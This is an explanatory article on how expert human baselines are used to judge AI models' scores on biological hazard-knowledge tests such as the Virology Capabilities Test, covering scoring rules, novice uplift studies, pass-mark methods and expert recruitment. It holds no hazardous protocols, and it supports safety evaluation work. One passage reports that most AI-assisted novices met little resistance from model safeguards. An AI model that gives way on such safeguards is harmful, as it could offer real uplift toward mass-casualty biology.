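# Expert Human Baselines for Dangerous-Knowledge Tests of AI Models

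## What expert baselines are and which tests use them

An expert baseline is the score that qualified human specialists get on a test that an AI model also takes. AI developers and outside evaluators use these baselines to judge whether a model has knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, especially in biology. The comparison became prominent in April 2025, when SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists with web access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

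Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with its flagship model in September, gives 55.78% on the same 322 questions. Astra sometimes declines to answer, so its score depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI counts every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper bound of 63.11%. SecureBio ran the test separately, excluded the refused questions, and got 57.8%, its highest VCT result for any model up to then. All three scores are more than twice the virologists' average.

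VCT is a hazard-knowledge test, a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, so a higher score means a greater possible danger. The questions themselves needn't be dangerous. SecureBio left out virology it judged too hazardous, and laboratories use every technique in the test daily for beneficial work. The worry is that someone growing a virus for bad reasons will run into much the same problems as someone growing it for good ones.

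A model takes such a test as a series of separate prompts. Software supplies the scenario, any image, and the possible answers, then checks the reply against the answer key. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai describes the task as working out which factors in the scenario to change, and acknowledges that it covers only a single turn of conversation. Because a model's answers vary between runs, SecureBio runs the whole test ten times or more and averages the results.

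*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. At that pace, one person would need 80 to 161 hours to answer all 322 questions, so each virologist answers only some of them.

### How a multi-select question works

Most of SecureBio's tests use multi-select questions, in which the test-taker must select every true statement and none of the false ones. Here is an invented example that doesn't involve viruses.

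A baker dissolves dried yeast in boiling water, mixes a dough and leaves it in a warm kitchen for two hours. It doesn't rise. A second dough, made with yeast from the same packet and lukewarm water, rises normally beside it. Which of these statements are true?

- A. The hot water probably killed the yeast.
- B. The yeast in the packet was too old to work.
- C. Another two hours in the same place would probably make the first dough rise.
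- D. Kneading in fresh yeast, softened in lukewarm water, could rescue the first dough once it has cooled.
- E. The kitchen was too cold for the first dough.

The right answer is A and D. The second dough rules out B and E, and C is wrong because dead yeast doesn't recover. Someone who marks only A has understood the main point but gets no credit, because VCT counts an answer only if the test-taker judges every statement correctly.

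This scoring lowers everyone's results. There are 32 ways to mark five statements, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, against 25% on an ordinary question with four options and one right answer. If mistakes on different statements are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 22%, of five-statement questions right. Someone who judges 89% of statements correctly gets about 56%. Those two results are very close to the virologists' average and Astra's score, respectively. This is only an illustration, because real VCT questions have between four and ten statements and mistakes within a question are surely correlated. But it suggests that a score of 22% is compatible with a fair amount of competence, and that the gap between virologists and models is narrower per statement than in the headline figures.

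Zhang and colleagues also scored participants more leniently, by counting how many marks a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. Published comparisons with experts mostly use the strict score.

### The tests and what they ask for

The tests differ most in whether they cover practical troubleshooting or textbook knowledge. VCT covers practical troubleshooting. SecureBio wanted questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down and that junior researchers pick up from colleagues. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was just under six years), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer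 by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only, and some evaluators use just the text-only questions. The answer key is based on what a few virologists agreed was right, so a low score means disagreeing with them, which is usually but perhaps not always the same as being wrong.

SecureBio has since built two text-only tests on the same pattern. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on a short list of pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying for misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, so of the three tests it is the least specific to hazardous work. SecureBio also runs World Class Bio, which has 96 questions on very rare specialist knowledge. The model answers in its own words, and a grader checks each answer against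 a list of things it must and must not contain.

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a broad set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. Its questions present published laboratory protocols with planted errors and ask how to fix the procedure given the bad result. The original test is multiple choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions as short-answer questions and had 19 scientists with PhDs take that version. BioLP-bench also tests whether a model can reason about common laboratory protocols and troubleshoot them.

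The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is one of the more textbook-like tests, with multiple-choice questions that include 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) write that these questions are more like a science quiz. They point out that WMDP was designed for a different purpose, to help developers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. They consider VCT substantially more informative about real danger than either WMDP or LAB-Bench. They also make the good point that a planted error in ProtocolQA may not resemble the errors people actually make, and that anyone with bad intentions could look up the correct published protocol.

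In the table, the expert scores for VCT come from SecureBio, those for HPCT and MBCT from Zhang and colleagues, and the one for short-answer ProtocolQA from OpenAI. The three Astra scores come from OpenAI's system card. For multiple-choice ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and WMDP, both the expert and model scores come from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on VCT's release. The MBCT score for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

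| Test | What it asks for | Experts | A model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology troubleshooting | 22.1% | 55.8% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| HPCT | Troubleshooting with high-concern pathogens | 31.0% | 65.9%, refusals left out (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| MBCT | Troubleshooting in general molecular biology | 32.5% | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Fixing planted errors | 79% | 78% (o3, 2025) |
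| ProtocolQA, short answer | Fixing planted errors | 54% (80th percentile, not the average) | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| BioLP-bench | Troubleshooting common protocols | 38% | 34% (o4-mini, 2025) |
| WMDP | Textbook knowledge | 60% | about 87% (o1) |

The models in the last column were released at different times, so the rows shouldn't be ranked against one another. The 2025 entries show how models performed when VCT came out and are no guide to what current models can do.

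The two ProtocolQA rows look inconsistent because they come from different versions of the test. In 2025, o3 matched the experts on the multiple-choice version. About seventeen months later, a much stronger model scored 41.4% on the short-answer version, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. Experts also seem to score lower on short answers. The expert at the 80th percentile reached only 54%, while the average on the multiple-choice version was 79%. An expert baseline therefore applies only to the version of the test that the experts took.

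OpenAI also runs two private tests, whose questions have never appeared online. TroubleshootingBench has 156 short-answer questions, based on 52 protocols that scientists wrote from their own bench work and on their descriptions of realistic ways those protocols go wrong. Twelve independent experts with PhDs supplied its baseline. The other test, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI suspects that both tests are at or near saturation, meaning that models score too high for their scores to distinguish between them, and is considering retiring both.

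### Experts, novices and uplift

For the baseline on that 60-question set, OpenAI took the most common expert response to each question, scored those answers as if one person had given them, and got 80%. This is a consensus baseline, one score built from several experts' separate answers. A team baseline is the score of several experts answering together. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models, which it doesn't name, scored between 55% and 61% on VCT, about level with teams of top virologists. The month before, SecureBio had tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and got 52.0%, SecureBio's record at the time, so the newspaper's range presumably comes from someone else's runs.

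A novice baseline is the score of people without relevant training, and it means little unless the reader knows whether they had help from an AI model. Zhang and colleagues had ten people from backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science work through the question-and-answer tests, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the web. On VCT they scored 5.1% with the web alone, roughly what they would get by marking each of a question's four statements at random. With the models they scored 27.7%, above the experts. On HPCT their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with the models, also above the experts, but on MBCT they scored 25.3% with the models, below the experts.

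The models' effect on those ten people is called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other tools such as web search. Across all eight sets of tasks in the study, including coding tasks done by a separate group of 47 people, the estimated uplift was an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is wide, and the question-and-answer results come from only ten people, but the gap on VCT is large enough that it is unlikely to be all noise.

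Uplift and expert baselines measure different things, though people often confuse them. When o3 outscored the virologists, it took the test alone. A model could in principle beat every expert and still help novices little, if they asked it the wrong questions or didn't believe its answers. Something similar happened in the study, where models working alone often beat the novices using them. On MBCT, model-only accuracy was 49.2%, nearly double the accuracy of novices with AI help.

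### How human comparison reached hazard tests

People were comparing machines with humans long before any of these tests existed. The builders of chess programs could easily measure a program by having it play a strong human. Makers of question-and-answer tests for language models used a weaker comparison, in which they had some people answer the same questions and reported the human score beside the models' scores.

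Ho and Berg found that models were below the expert baselines on most public biology tests in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight tests. Top scores on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold over that period. To compare tests of very different difficulty, Justen summarizes the results by rescaling each score as (model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy), so that 0 is expert level and 1 is a perfect score. On that scale, o3's headline VCT result is (0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221), or about 0.28. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist on VCT was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it dates to February 2024, more than a year before the test was available.

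Hazard tests had their own reason to compare models with experts. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that biological weapons have been rare partly because so few people have the skills, and it estimates that there are a few hundred virologists from top programmes. If that is right, a test should find out whether a model can supply what those few people know. The model's score alone can't show this. A score of 43.8% would fail most exams, and it looked alarming only when compared with the virologists' 22.1%. OpenAI reasons similarly. It suspects that learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it tests models on those skills and uses expert scores as thresholds that prompt a closer look at safeguards.

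## Why compare with experts and not with other models

A model's rank among other models on a hazard-knowledge test doesn't show how dangerous it is, and neither does its raw score. Comparison with other models is the cheapest way to judge the score, because it doesn't require recruiting and paying virologists.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scored 33.6% on VCT, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% on BioLP-bench, which also covers laboratory troubleshooting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than most virologists (AI Frontiers puts it at the 75th percentile), while o4-mini fell four points short of the average expert's 38%. A safety team that saw only the two scores would have no reason to worry about one model more than the other.

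A raw score depends heavily on how hard the question-writers made the test. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976), a monograph on pass marks in education, shows how a small change to a question can alter its difficulty. A reading test for American second-graders had two questions on the same narrow skill, recognising words spelled with "ir". When the word was "firm", 56% of the children answered correctly, and when it was "girl", 88% did. Hazard-knowledge tests differ from one another far more than those two questions do.

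A model's rank among other models can change even when the model doesn't. o3 led the models in VCT's first results in April 2025. Newer models have since passed it, but someone using o3 to rescue a failed experiment would get the same help now as then. A top-ranked model can also be worse than experts. In early 2023, even the best models scored below the expert baselines on most public biology tests.

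An expert baseline adjusts for the difficulty of the test, and it does not change when companies release new models. People also know what experts can do outside the test. Practising virologists grow viruses for a living, so if a model outscores them on questions about growing viruses, that is at least some evidence that it has knowledge that matters in a laboratory.

### Reading a score against people or against a skill

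Education researchers have argued for about sixty years over whether to judge a test-taker against other people or against the skill itself. James Popham, who took part in that argument, tells its history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews by comparing each one with earlier trainees. This norm-referenced approach worked well for filling a limited number of places with the best candidates. Glaser later promoted teaching materials that brought nearly every student close to a perfect score, so comparing students with one another was no longer useful. In 1963 he proposed reading a score against a defined body of knowledge or skill, which he called criterion-referenced measurement.

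Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 difficult words. Under a criterion-referenced interpretation, a student who scores 90% has mastered about 90% of the list. Under a norm-referenced interpretation, the same student might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well everyone else spelled. Popham stresses that the labels apply to interpretations and not to tests, so the same score can be interpreted both ways.

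o3's 43.8% on VCT has at least three. It was above most virologists, it was above the other models, and it was 43.8% of a particular set of troubleshooting questions. A safety team would ideally want a fuller version of the last one, something like "this model can solve most of the problems that stop a novice". VCT can't supply that, because nobody drew its questions as a representative sample of the problems that come up in virology. They are problems that the contributors happened to have met, minus the ones that non-experts could solve with a web search.

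Even a perfect sample would not show how high a score is dangerous, and people are bad at setting such thresholds by judgement alone. Glass describes a 1976 experiment by Andrews and Hecht, in which eight judges set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional exam twice, using two established methods. They decided that a minimally competent candidate should get 69% of the questions right under one method and 46% under the other. Glass estimates that about 7% of candidates would pass with the higher mark and 63% with the lower one.

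Using real people's scores avoids that guesswork, but Glass objects to it as well. California had set the pass mark of one school-leaving exam at the median graduating senior's score, which he points out is still norm-referencing. By the same reasoning, an expert baseline is norm-referenced, with virologists as the norm group. This seems right, so a score above the experts' doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

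Virologists, unlike most norm groups, have shown their ability outside the test, in their own laboratories. Glass reports that Glaser used "criterion" in an older sense, to mean the real-life performance that a test is supposed to predict. One of Glass's examples is a cashier's speed and accuracy at the till. Another model usually has no record of such performance, so comparing two models compares one system of uncertain real-world ability with another.

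### Setting a pass mark from two groups

Testing specialists can use this sort of outside evidence to set a pass mark. Livingston and Zieky (1982) describe one way to do so, the contrasting-groups method, in *Passing Scores*, and Zieky and Perie reprint the description in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. Judges who know the test-takers' skills, but haven't seen their scores, sort them into a qualified group and an unqualified group. The tester then calculates the share of test-takers at each score level who are qualified, and smooths out irregularities caused by small numbers. The simplest pass mark is the score at which that share reaches 50%.

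In a hypothetical case, a hundred working virologists and a hundred biology graduates who have never worked in a virology laboratory take the same test.

| Score | Virologists | Other graduates | Share who are virologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9% | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 10–19% | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| 20–29% | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| 30–39% | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 40% or more | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The share of people who are qualified reaches 50% at a score of about 20%, so that is the pass mark if passing an unqualified person is as bad as failing a qualified one. Often the two aren't equally bad. If passing an unqualified person does twice as much harm, Zieky and Perie would raise the mark to the score at which 67% of people are qualified.

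On a hazard-knowledge test, the adjustment goes the other way. "Qualified" now means able to help with something dangerous, and overlooking such a model is presumably worse than raising a false alarm. If it is three times worse, the cutoff belongs where the qualified share is 25%, a score of about 13% in the example. The average virologist there scores about 30%, and plenty who score below average can still do the work. A developer who waited for a model to beat the average expert would therefore react later than the method recommends under either assumption.

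The method doesn't transfer neatly to models, though. The share at each score depends on how many people of each kind take the test. With 300 graduates instead of 100, and the same spread of scores, the 50% point in the example moves from about 20% to about 29%. To correct for this, Zieky and Perie suggest making the sample at each score level representative of everyone who scores there. This makes sense for schoolchildren, but there is no population of models in which some known fraction is dangerous. They also suggest at least 100 people in each group, far more than most hazard tests have had.

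An expert score is only useful as a pass mark if it means the same thing for a model as for a person. Someone who scores 30% on VCT has usually spent years working in a lab and has skills the test doesn't cover. A model with the same score may have none of those skills, or may know a great deal that virologists don't. Human scores can indicate when a model needs closer study, but they can't show what a novice could do with it.

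### Novices, experts and models on the same tests

Finding that out requires testing novices as well. Zhang and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, did so in their February 2026 uplift study, which reports scores for novices with only the web, novices with AI models, experts with only the web, and models on their own.

Of the 57 novices, ten took the question-and-answer tests over two months. They alternated between the web-only and AI conditions, so differences in ability between people mattered less. The other 47 did the coding and design tasks. They had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, and each typically did one long task in a single condition. In the web-only condition, people had to use a search setting that leaves out Google's AI summaries. In the AI condition, they could consult several models and compare the answers. The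 models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all well behind the current leaders.

Participants could spend up to 90 minutes on each multi-select question, compared with 15 to 30 for the experts, and up to 13 hours on the longest task. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were. The platform logged messages to the models it hosted, and the researchers who ran the sessions didn't have the answers to the private tests. Most participants doing written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat.

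Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The paper's abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Someone who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 raises their accuracy to about 18%. The paper's adjusted estimate is similar, a rise from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

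Four of the tests had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on all but MBCT. Models working alone often beat the novices using them, but on HPCT the assisted novices and the average model scored almost the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, novices with AI scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better on these tests. This is slightly uncomfortable, since most people would call checking the answers good practice, and 83.1% of the assisted participants tried to do so.

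The only set of tasks that showed no gain from AI was a long virology design exercise, on which people scored 58.2% with the web and 53.4% with AI. All participants had received the scientific paper they most needed, which probably removed much of the help a model could have given. The instructions also accidentally left out a required section, so this result is weak evidence either way.

The other results have weaknesses too. The study used 60 VCT questions, with two participants answering each. If those answers split about evenly between the conditions, the 5.1% that novices scored with only the web is about three correct answers out of 60. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The experts probably didn't answer the same selection of questions, since their VCT score of 22.2% is almost identical to the average that SecureBio had already published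 for the whole test. The gap between novices with and without AI is too wide for these problems to explain, but the 5.5-point gap between AI-assisted novices and experts on VCT is less certain.

### Placing a model between novice and expert

With a novice score and an expert score on the same test, an evaluator can put any model on a common scale:

position = (model − novice) / (expert − novice)

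A position of 0 means the model did as well as novices with only the web, and 1 means it matched the average expert. On HPCT, novices with the web scored 10.4%, experts 31.0% and the average model in the study 41.1%, which gives (41.1 − 10.4) / (31.0 − 10.4), or about 1.5. The table applies the formula to that test and to VCT, where the novices scored 5.1% and the experts 22.2%. The human scores and the average for models alone come from Zhang and colleagues, and the two GPT-6 Astra scores come from OpenAI's system card.

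| Test | Who took it | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Novices with AI | 27.7% | 1.3 |
| VCT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 1.7 |
| VCT | o3 | 43.8% | 2.3 |
| VCT | GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 3.0 |
| HPCT | Models alone, average | 41.1% | 1.5 |
| HPCT | Novices with AI | 41.3% | 1.5 |
| HPCT | GPT-6 Astra, refusals left out | 65.9% | 2.7 |

The novice-to-expert scale is most useful below 1, the expert score. A model that got 18% on VCT would be at 0.75, three quarters of the way from an untrained person's score to a virologist's. On Justen's scale, which runs from the expert score to a perfect score, the same model would be at −0.05, which sounds reassuring. If the worry is about untrained people, the novice-to-expert scale is more relevant.

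The formula treats every percentage point as worth the same, which is doubtful under all-or-nothing scoring. On the earlier simplification of five independent statements per question, the novices judged about 55% of statements correctly, against 74% for the experts, 85% for o3 and 89% for Astra. With these figures, the formula gives o3 1.6 instead of 2.3, and Astra 1.8 instead of 3.0. Both models are still clearly above the experts, but the size of the gap depends on a scoring rule that has nothing to do with danger. For the same reason, Astra's 3.0 doesn't mean that it is three times as skilled as a virologist.

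The calculation also depends on both human scores being reliable. If the novices had happened to get two more of the roughly 60 VCT questions right, o3's result would move from 2.3 to about 2.6. On a test where experts barely outscore novices, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either human score can change the result greatly.

The most important assumption is that the gap between novices' and experts' test scores reflects a gap in practical ability, and that a high-scoring model could raise a novice's ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, gives a reason to doubt this. Access to AI models didn't improve novices' completion of the main sequence of laboratory tasks, although so few people in either group finished it that the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect. Experts wrote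 the questions in tests like VCT in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

### The ratchet

Measuring against people has all of these problems, but measuring only against the previous model has a worse one, because each release can look unremarkable while the total change is very large.

In SecureBio's own VCT results, o3 scored 43.8%, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% a year later, and Astra scored 57.8% with refusals excluded. A developer that investigated only when a new model beat the last one by more than ten points would investigate neither GPT-5.5, which is 8.2 points above o3, nor Astra, which is 5.8 points above GPT-5.5, even though Astra is 14 points above o3. Counting the models released in between would make each step smaller. Compared with the virologists' average of 22.1%, the three scores are 2.0,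 2.4 and 2.6 times as high, and each warrants a closer look.

A rule that allows a gain of *d* points per release allows a gain of *n* × *d* points over *n* releases. If a model starts at the virologists' average and the rule allows ten points per release, the model could reach 92% in seven releases without breaking the rule. This can happen unintentionally, and frequent small releases make it easier.

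Competition can produce the same effect between companies. One developer releases a model slightly stronger than its rival's and argues that it adds little risk to what is already on the market. The rival then does the same. Each claim may be true when made, but after a few rounds both companies are selling models that neither would have released at the start.

A 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers warned that companies were starting to set their thresholds for concern so high that virologists with the skills to cause serious harm might not count as concerning, because they score below the leading models. If the reference point rises with the models, people who could do the dangerous work eventually fall below it.

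Unlike a baseline set by other models, an expert baseline doesn't rise when a company releases a new model, because virologists' scores stay the same. But once every leading model outscores the experts, as on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), every release triggers the same warning, and the comparison doesn't show which release deserves the most attention.

### What rank is good for

There are decent arguments for ranking models against one another more often. One is that expert baselines differ less from rankings than their defenders may think, because experts are also a reference group, as Glass's objection implies. Zieky and Perie go further and argue that all pass marks ultimately depend on norms, because people's ideas of what someone should be able to do come from what they have seen others do. They point out that nobody would require students to run a mile in three minutes.

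Comparisons between models are also cleaner. Two models can answer all 322 VCT questions ten times each under identical conditions, while each virologist answers only some of the questions, once. If the answer key contains a few errors, they will probably lower both models' scores by similar amounts and not change their order. Ranking is also suited to choosing a few from many, which is what Glaser's wartime colleagues used it for. An evaluator who can afford only one study with human participants should probably run it on the top-ranked model.

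The most serious argument for comparing with other models concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose that a model that scores 50% on VCT is free for anyone to download, and a company is about to release another that scores 51%. Someone with bad intentions would gain almost nothing from the second release, so holding it back would protect almost nobody. A comparison with experts doesn't show this, because both models score far above them.

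Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection for Zhang and colleagues' study, and the researchers added it to the models that participants could use. They found that this had no significant effect on the results. Only 11% of participants used it, so the evidence is weak, but the finding is what we would expect from the marginal argument when people already have several strong models to choose from.

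Whether the argument holds depends on what "already available" means. A model that people can download stays available for good, but a company can withdraw or restrict a model that it runs on its own servers, so a new release shouldn't get much credit for matching a model of that kind. Safeguards also matter, because equal scores in a test with safeguards switched off would hide the difference between an existing model that refuses dangerous requests and a new one that doesn't. In the study, 89.6% of assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards of the time weren't much of an obstacle. The coding behind that figure looks rough, though, because the same analysis recorded model refusals for 22.1% of participants in the web-only condition, who weren't supposed to be using a model at all.

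Marginal comparisons can also bring back the ratchet, since "what people can already do" includes using whatever models companies released last month. The web-only condition in Zhang and colleagues' study avoids this by measuring what people can do without AI models, which doesn't change with each release, even if few people now search the web that way. Comparing a new model with current models estimates what one more release would add today, while comparing it with unaided novices estimates how much AI models have added altogether. The first estimate could be close to zero and the second large, so a developer that publishes only the comparison with current models leaves out the result most relevant to whether safeguards should exist at all.

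## Deciding who counts as an expert and recruiting them

An expert score depends on who took the test, and Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ABC-Bench* that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert. They chose one definition for their computer-based biology tasks and suggest that other kinds of expert would score differently.

Sources describe the same group of experts differently. About three dozen virologists produced VCT's 22.1% expert baseline. Anthropic calls them "world-class experts", the Hindustan Times calls them leading experts, and OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses the phrase "average human expert". They are capable virologists, but a doctoral student could meet SecureBio's entry requirement, and they averaged about six years in research, which rarely makes anyone world-class. Readers will presumably worry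 more if they hear that a model beats world-class experts than if they hear that it beats a typical postdoc, although both descriptions fit the same result.

### Choosing the population

It makes sense to write down the claim first and then work out who would have to take the test for the results to support it.

If the claim is that a model knows enough to get a beginner through ordinary laboratory problems, the natural comparison is with the least experienced people who can do such work unaided, probably doctoral students a few years into their research. They would probably score lower than established scientists, so models would match them sooner. This lower baseline suits the worry about an amateur working alone, who needs only competent help.

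Most published baselines use working bench scientists. OpenAI counts someone as an expert if they have a PhD in a relevant field, such as virology, genetics or microbiology, and at least a year of laboratory work. This fits the worry that a model could replace the trained biologist a small group would otherwise have to recruit. The definition is easy to check against a CV, but it is broad enough to include a geneticist who has never grown a virus.

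Extra requirements can change the population in ways that are easy to miss. Liu and colleagues used tasks that involve writing code, so they recruited people with a biology PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python. On a DNA design task, 12 of these recruits averaged 33%.

The 12 scores behind that average were oddly spread, and they can be roughly reconstructed from the published percentiles. Models that averaged 70% to 75% outscored seven of the 12 people. A model that averaged 76% outscored eleven, and a model with a perfect score didn't outscore the twelfth. So four people must have scored about 75% and one must have scored 100%. Those five scores add up to about 4.0 (4 × 0.75 + 1), which is also roughly the total for all 12 people, given their 33% average. The other seven must therefore have scored close to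 zero.

More than half of these experts therefore scored zero or close to it, so Liu and colleagues' finding that every model beat the median expert means very little on this task. The researchers suspect that the coding format held the experts back, since a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool. But the experts made mistakes in biology as well as in programming, so it isn't clear which skill the seven lacked.

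Specialists in the exact subfield are the right comparison when the attacker lacks an adviser who has seen the same problem before. They should score higher than biologists in general, which raises the baseline. VCT and HPCT both use such specialists.

People with weapons-programme experience would be suitable experts for testing a claim about a whole attack. OpenAI's multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge cover five stages, from the first idea to release, but the experts who answered them qualified with a PhD and a year of laboratory work. Ordinary university research gives people little practice in the later stages. Veterans of weapons programmes would presumably do better on those stages but might do worse than current academics on modern laboratory methods, so it is hard to guess whether including them would raise or lower the expert baseline.

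People who have worked directly on weapons are very hard to recruit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes an invented example of a well-described expert sample. The sample has 15 people, five of them with government or military experience in assessing biological threats, but even this example warns that few had worked directly on weapons. Researchers mostly learn from such people through interviews. For example, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, quoted in the Hindustan Times, recorded oral histories of Cold War programmes.

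Comparing models with the world's best experts suits a different threat, a well-funded group that already employs people with PhDs. A model that only matches those employees might save them time, but it wouldn't tell them much that they couldn't work out themselves. World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge, comes closest to this comparison. Some of OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions also go beyond ordinary expertise, because answering them may require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field.

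The world's best experts rarely have time for tests, so evaluators use the top performers in an ordinary group of experts instead. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of its 12 experts, roughly the third-best person. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well models plan AI experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave each of eight tasks to at least two experts and kept only the best attempt. They also paid their 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. This is a reasonable way to set a more demanding baseline, but the best of two or three people may still fall short of the best in the field.

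The same caution applies to claims that a model outscored every expert. SecureBio reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human subject-matter expert on each of its knowledge tests, but for VCT, that comparison covered only about three dozen virologists.

Where a developer sets the threshold within an expert group can matter as much as who is in the group. When VCT came out, AI Frontiers reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored 67% of the virologists, o1 89% and o3 95%. A developer using the median virologist as the threshold would have dated the crossing to February 2024, SecureBio's date for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the same virologists and questions but a threshold at the top tenth, o1 would have fallen just short, and the crossing would have come with o3 in April 2025, fourteen months later.

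### Testing people on their own speciality

SecureBio gave each virologist only VCT questions from their own subfield, leaving out any they had written or reviewed. An evaluator can then score a model on the same questions and see whether the model or the expert did better.

Matching questions to each expert's speciality raises the human score because nobody knows all of virology. For example, a hypothetical virologist gets 30% of questions right in her own speciality, which makes up a tenth of the test, and 10% right elsewhere. She would score 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12% on the full test, but 30% on the questions matched to her speciality.

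Testing experts only within their own specialities is the fairer comparison if the question is whether a model can replace a good adviser. Someone with a problem would consult a specialist in that area, and a model shouldn't get credit for beating a virologist on techniques she has never used. Testing them this way also makes VCT's result more striking. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists "even within their sub-areas of specialization".

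Matching questions to each expert's speciality doesn't measure breadth, however. A model that scores 40% on the whole test looks slightly better than the virologist when compared with her 30% on matched questions, but more than three times as good when compared with her 12% on the whole test. The second comparison may be more accurate for a project that runs into problems in five specialities, because the model would be replacing five advisers. Published VCT percentiles leave out this advantage. A team of specialists who answered the whole test together would be a better comparison for a broad project, but would be even harder to recruit.

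The organisers also have to decide how narrowly to define a speciality. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, covers biology, chemistry and physics, so matching people to questions by subject alone would have been of little use. It instead matched each person's expertise to particular subdomains. Finer matching makes each comparison fairer but leaves fewer people per question. If 36 virologists were divided evenly among 12 subfields, each subfield would have three.

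Even an expert in the same subfield as a VCT question may never have encountered the particular failure it is based on, which is probably one reason specialists scored so low. This difficulty is realistic, since a novice's experiments will also go wrong in unfamiliar ways.

A group's average is harder to interpret when each expert answers different questions. SecureBio reports that its experts often receive only a subset of the questions, and model developers who use the baseline sometimes repeat this caveat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the human figure for HPCT comes from subsets tailored to each expert, while its models, which scored 48.3% to 61%, took the complete test. It also describes 31% as exceeding the median expert, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 31.0% as the experts' own score. This discrepancy would matter for a model scoring 32%, though it hardly matters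 for one scoring 61%.

### Recruiting from a small field

AI Frontiers counts a few hundred virologists in top programmes. Only some of them will have handled the pathogens that HPCT covers, because high-containment laboratory work requires facility certification, security clearance, special training and continuing medical checks. An evaluator who needs several people in each subfield may have to recruit a large share of everyone qualified.

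The obvious first recruits are people the test-makers already know, especially the question-writers. AI Frontiers credits 57 virologists with helping to develop VCT, presumably those of the 68 original contributors whose questions survived editing. SecureBio barred people from answering their own questions, which suggests that at least some of these virologists also took the test.

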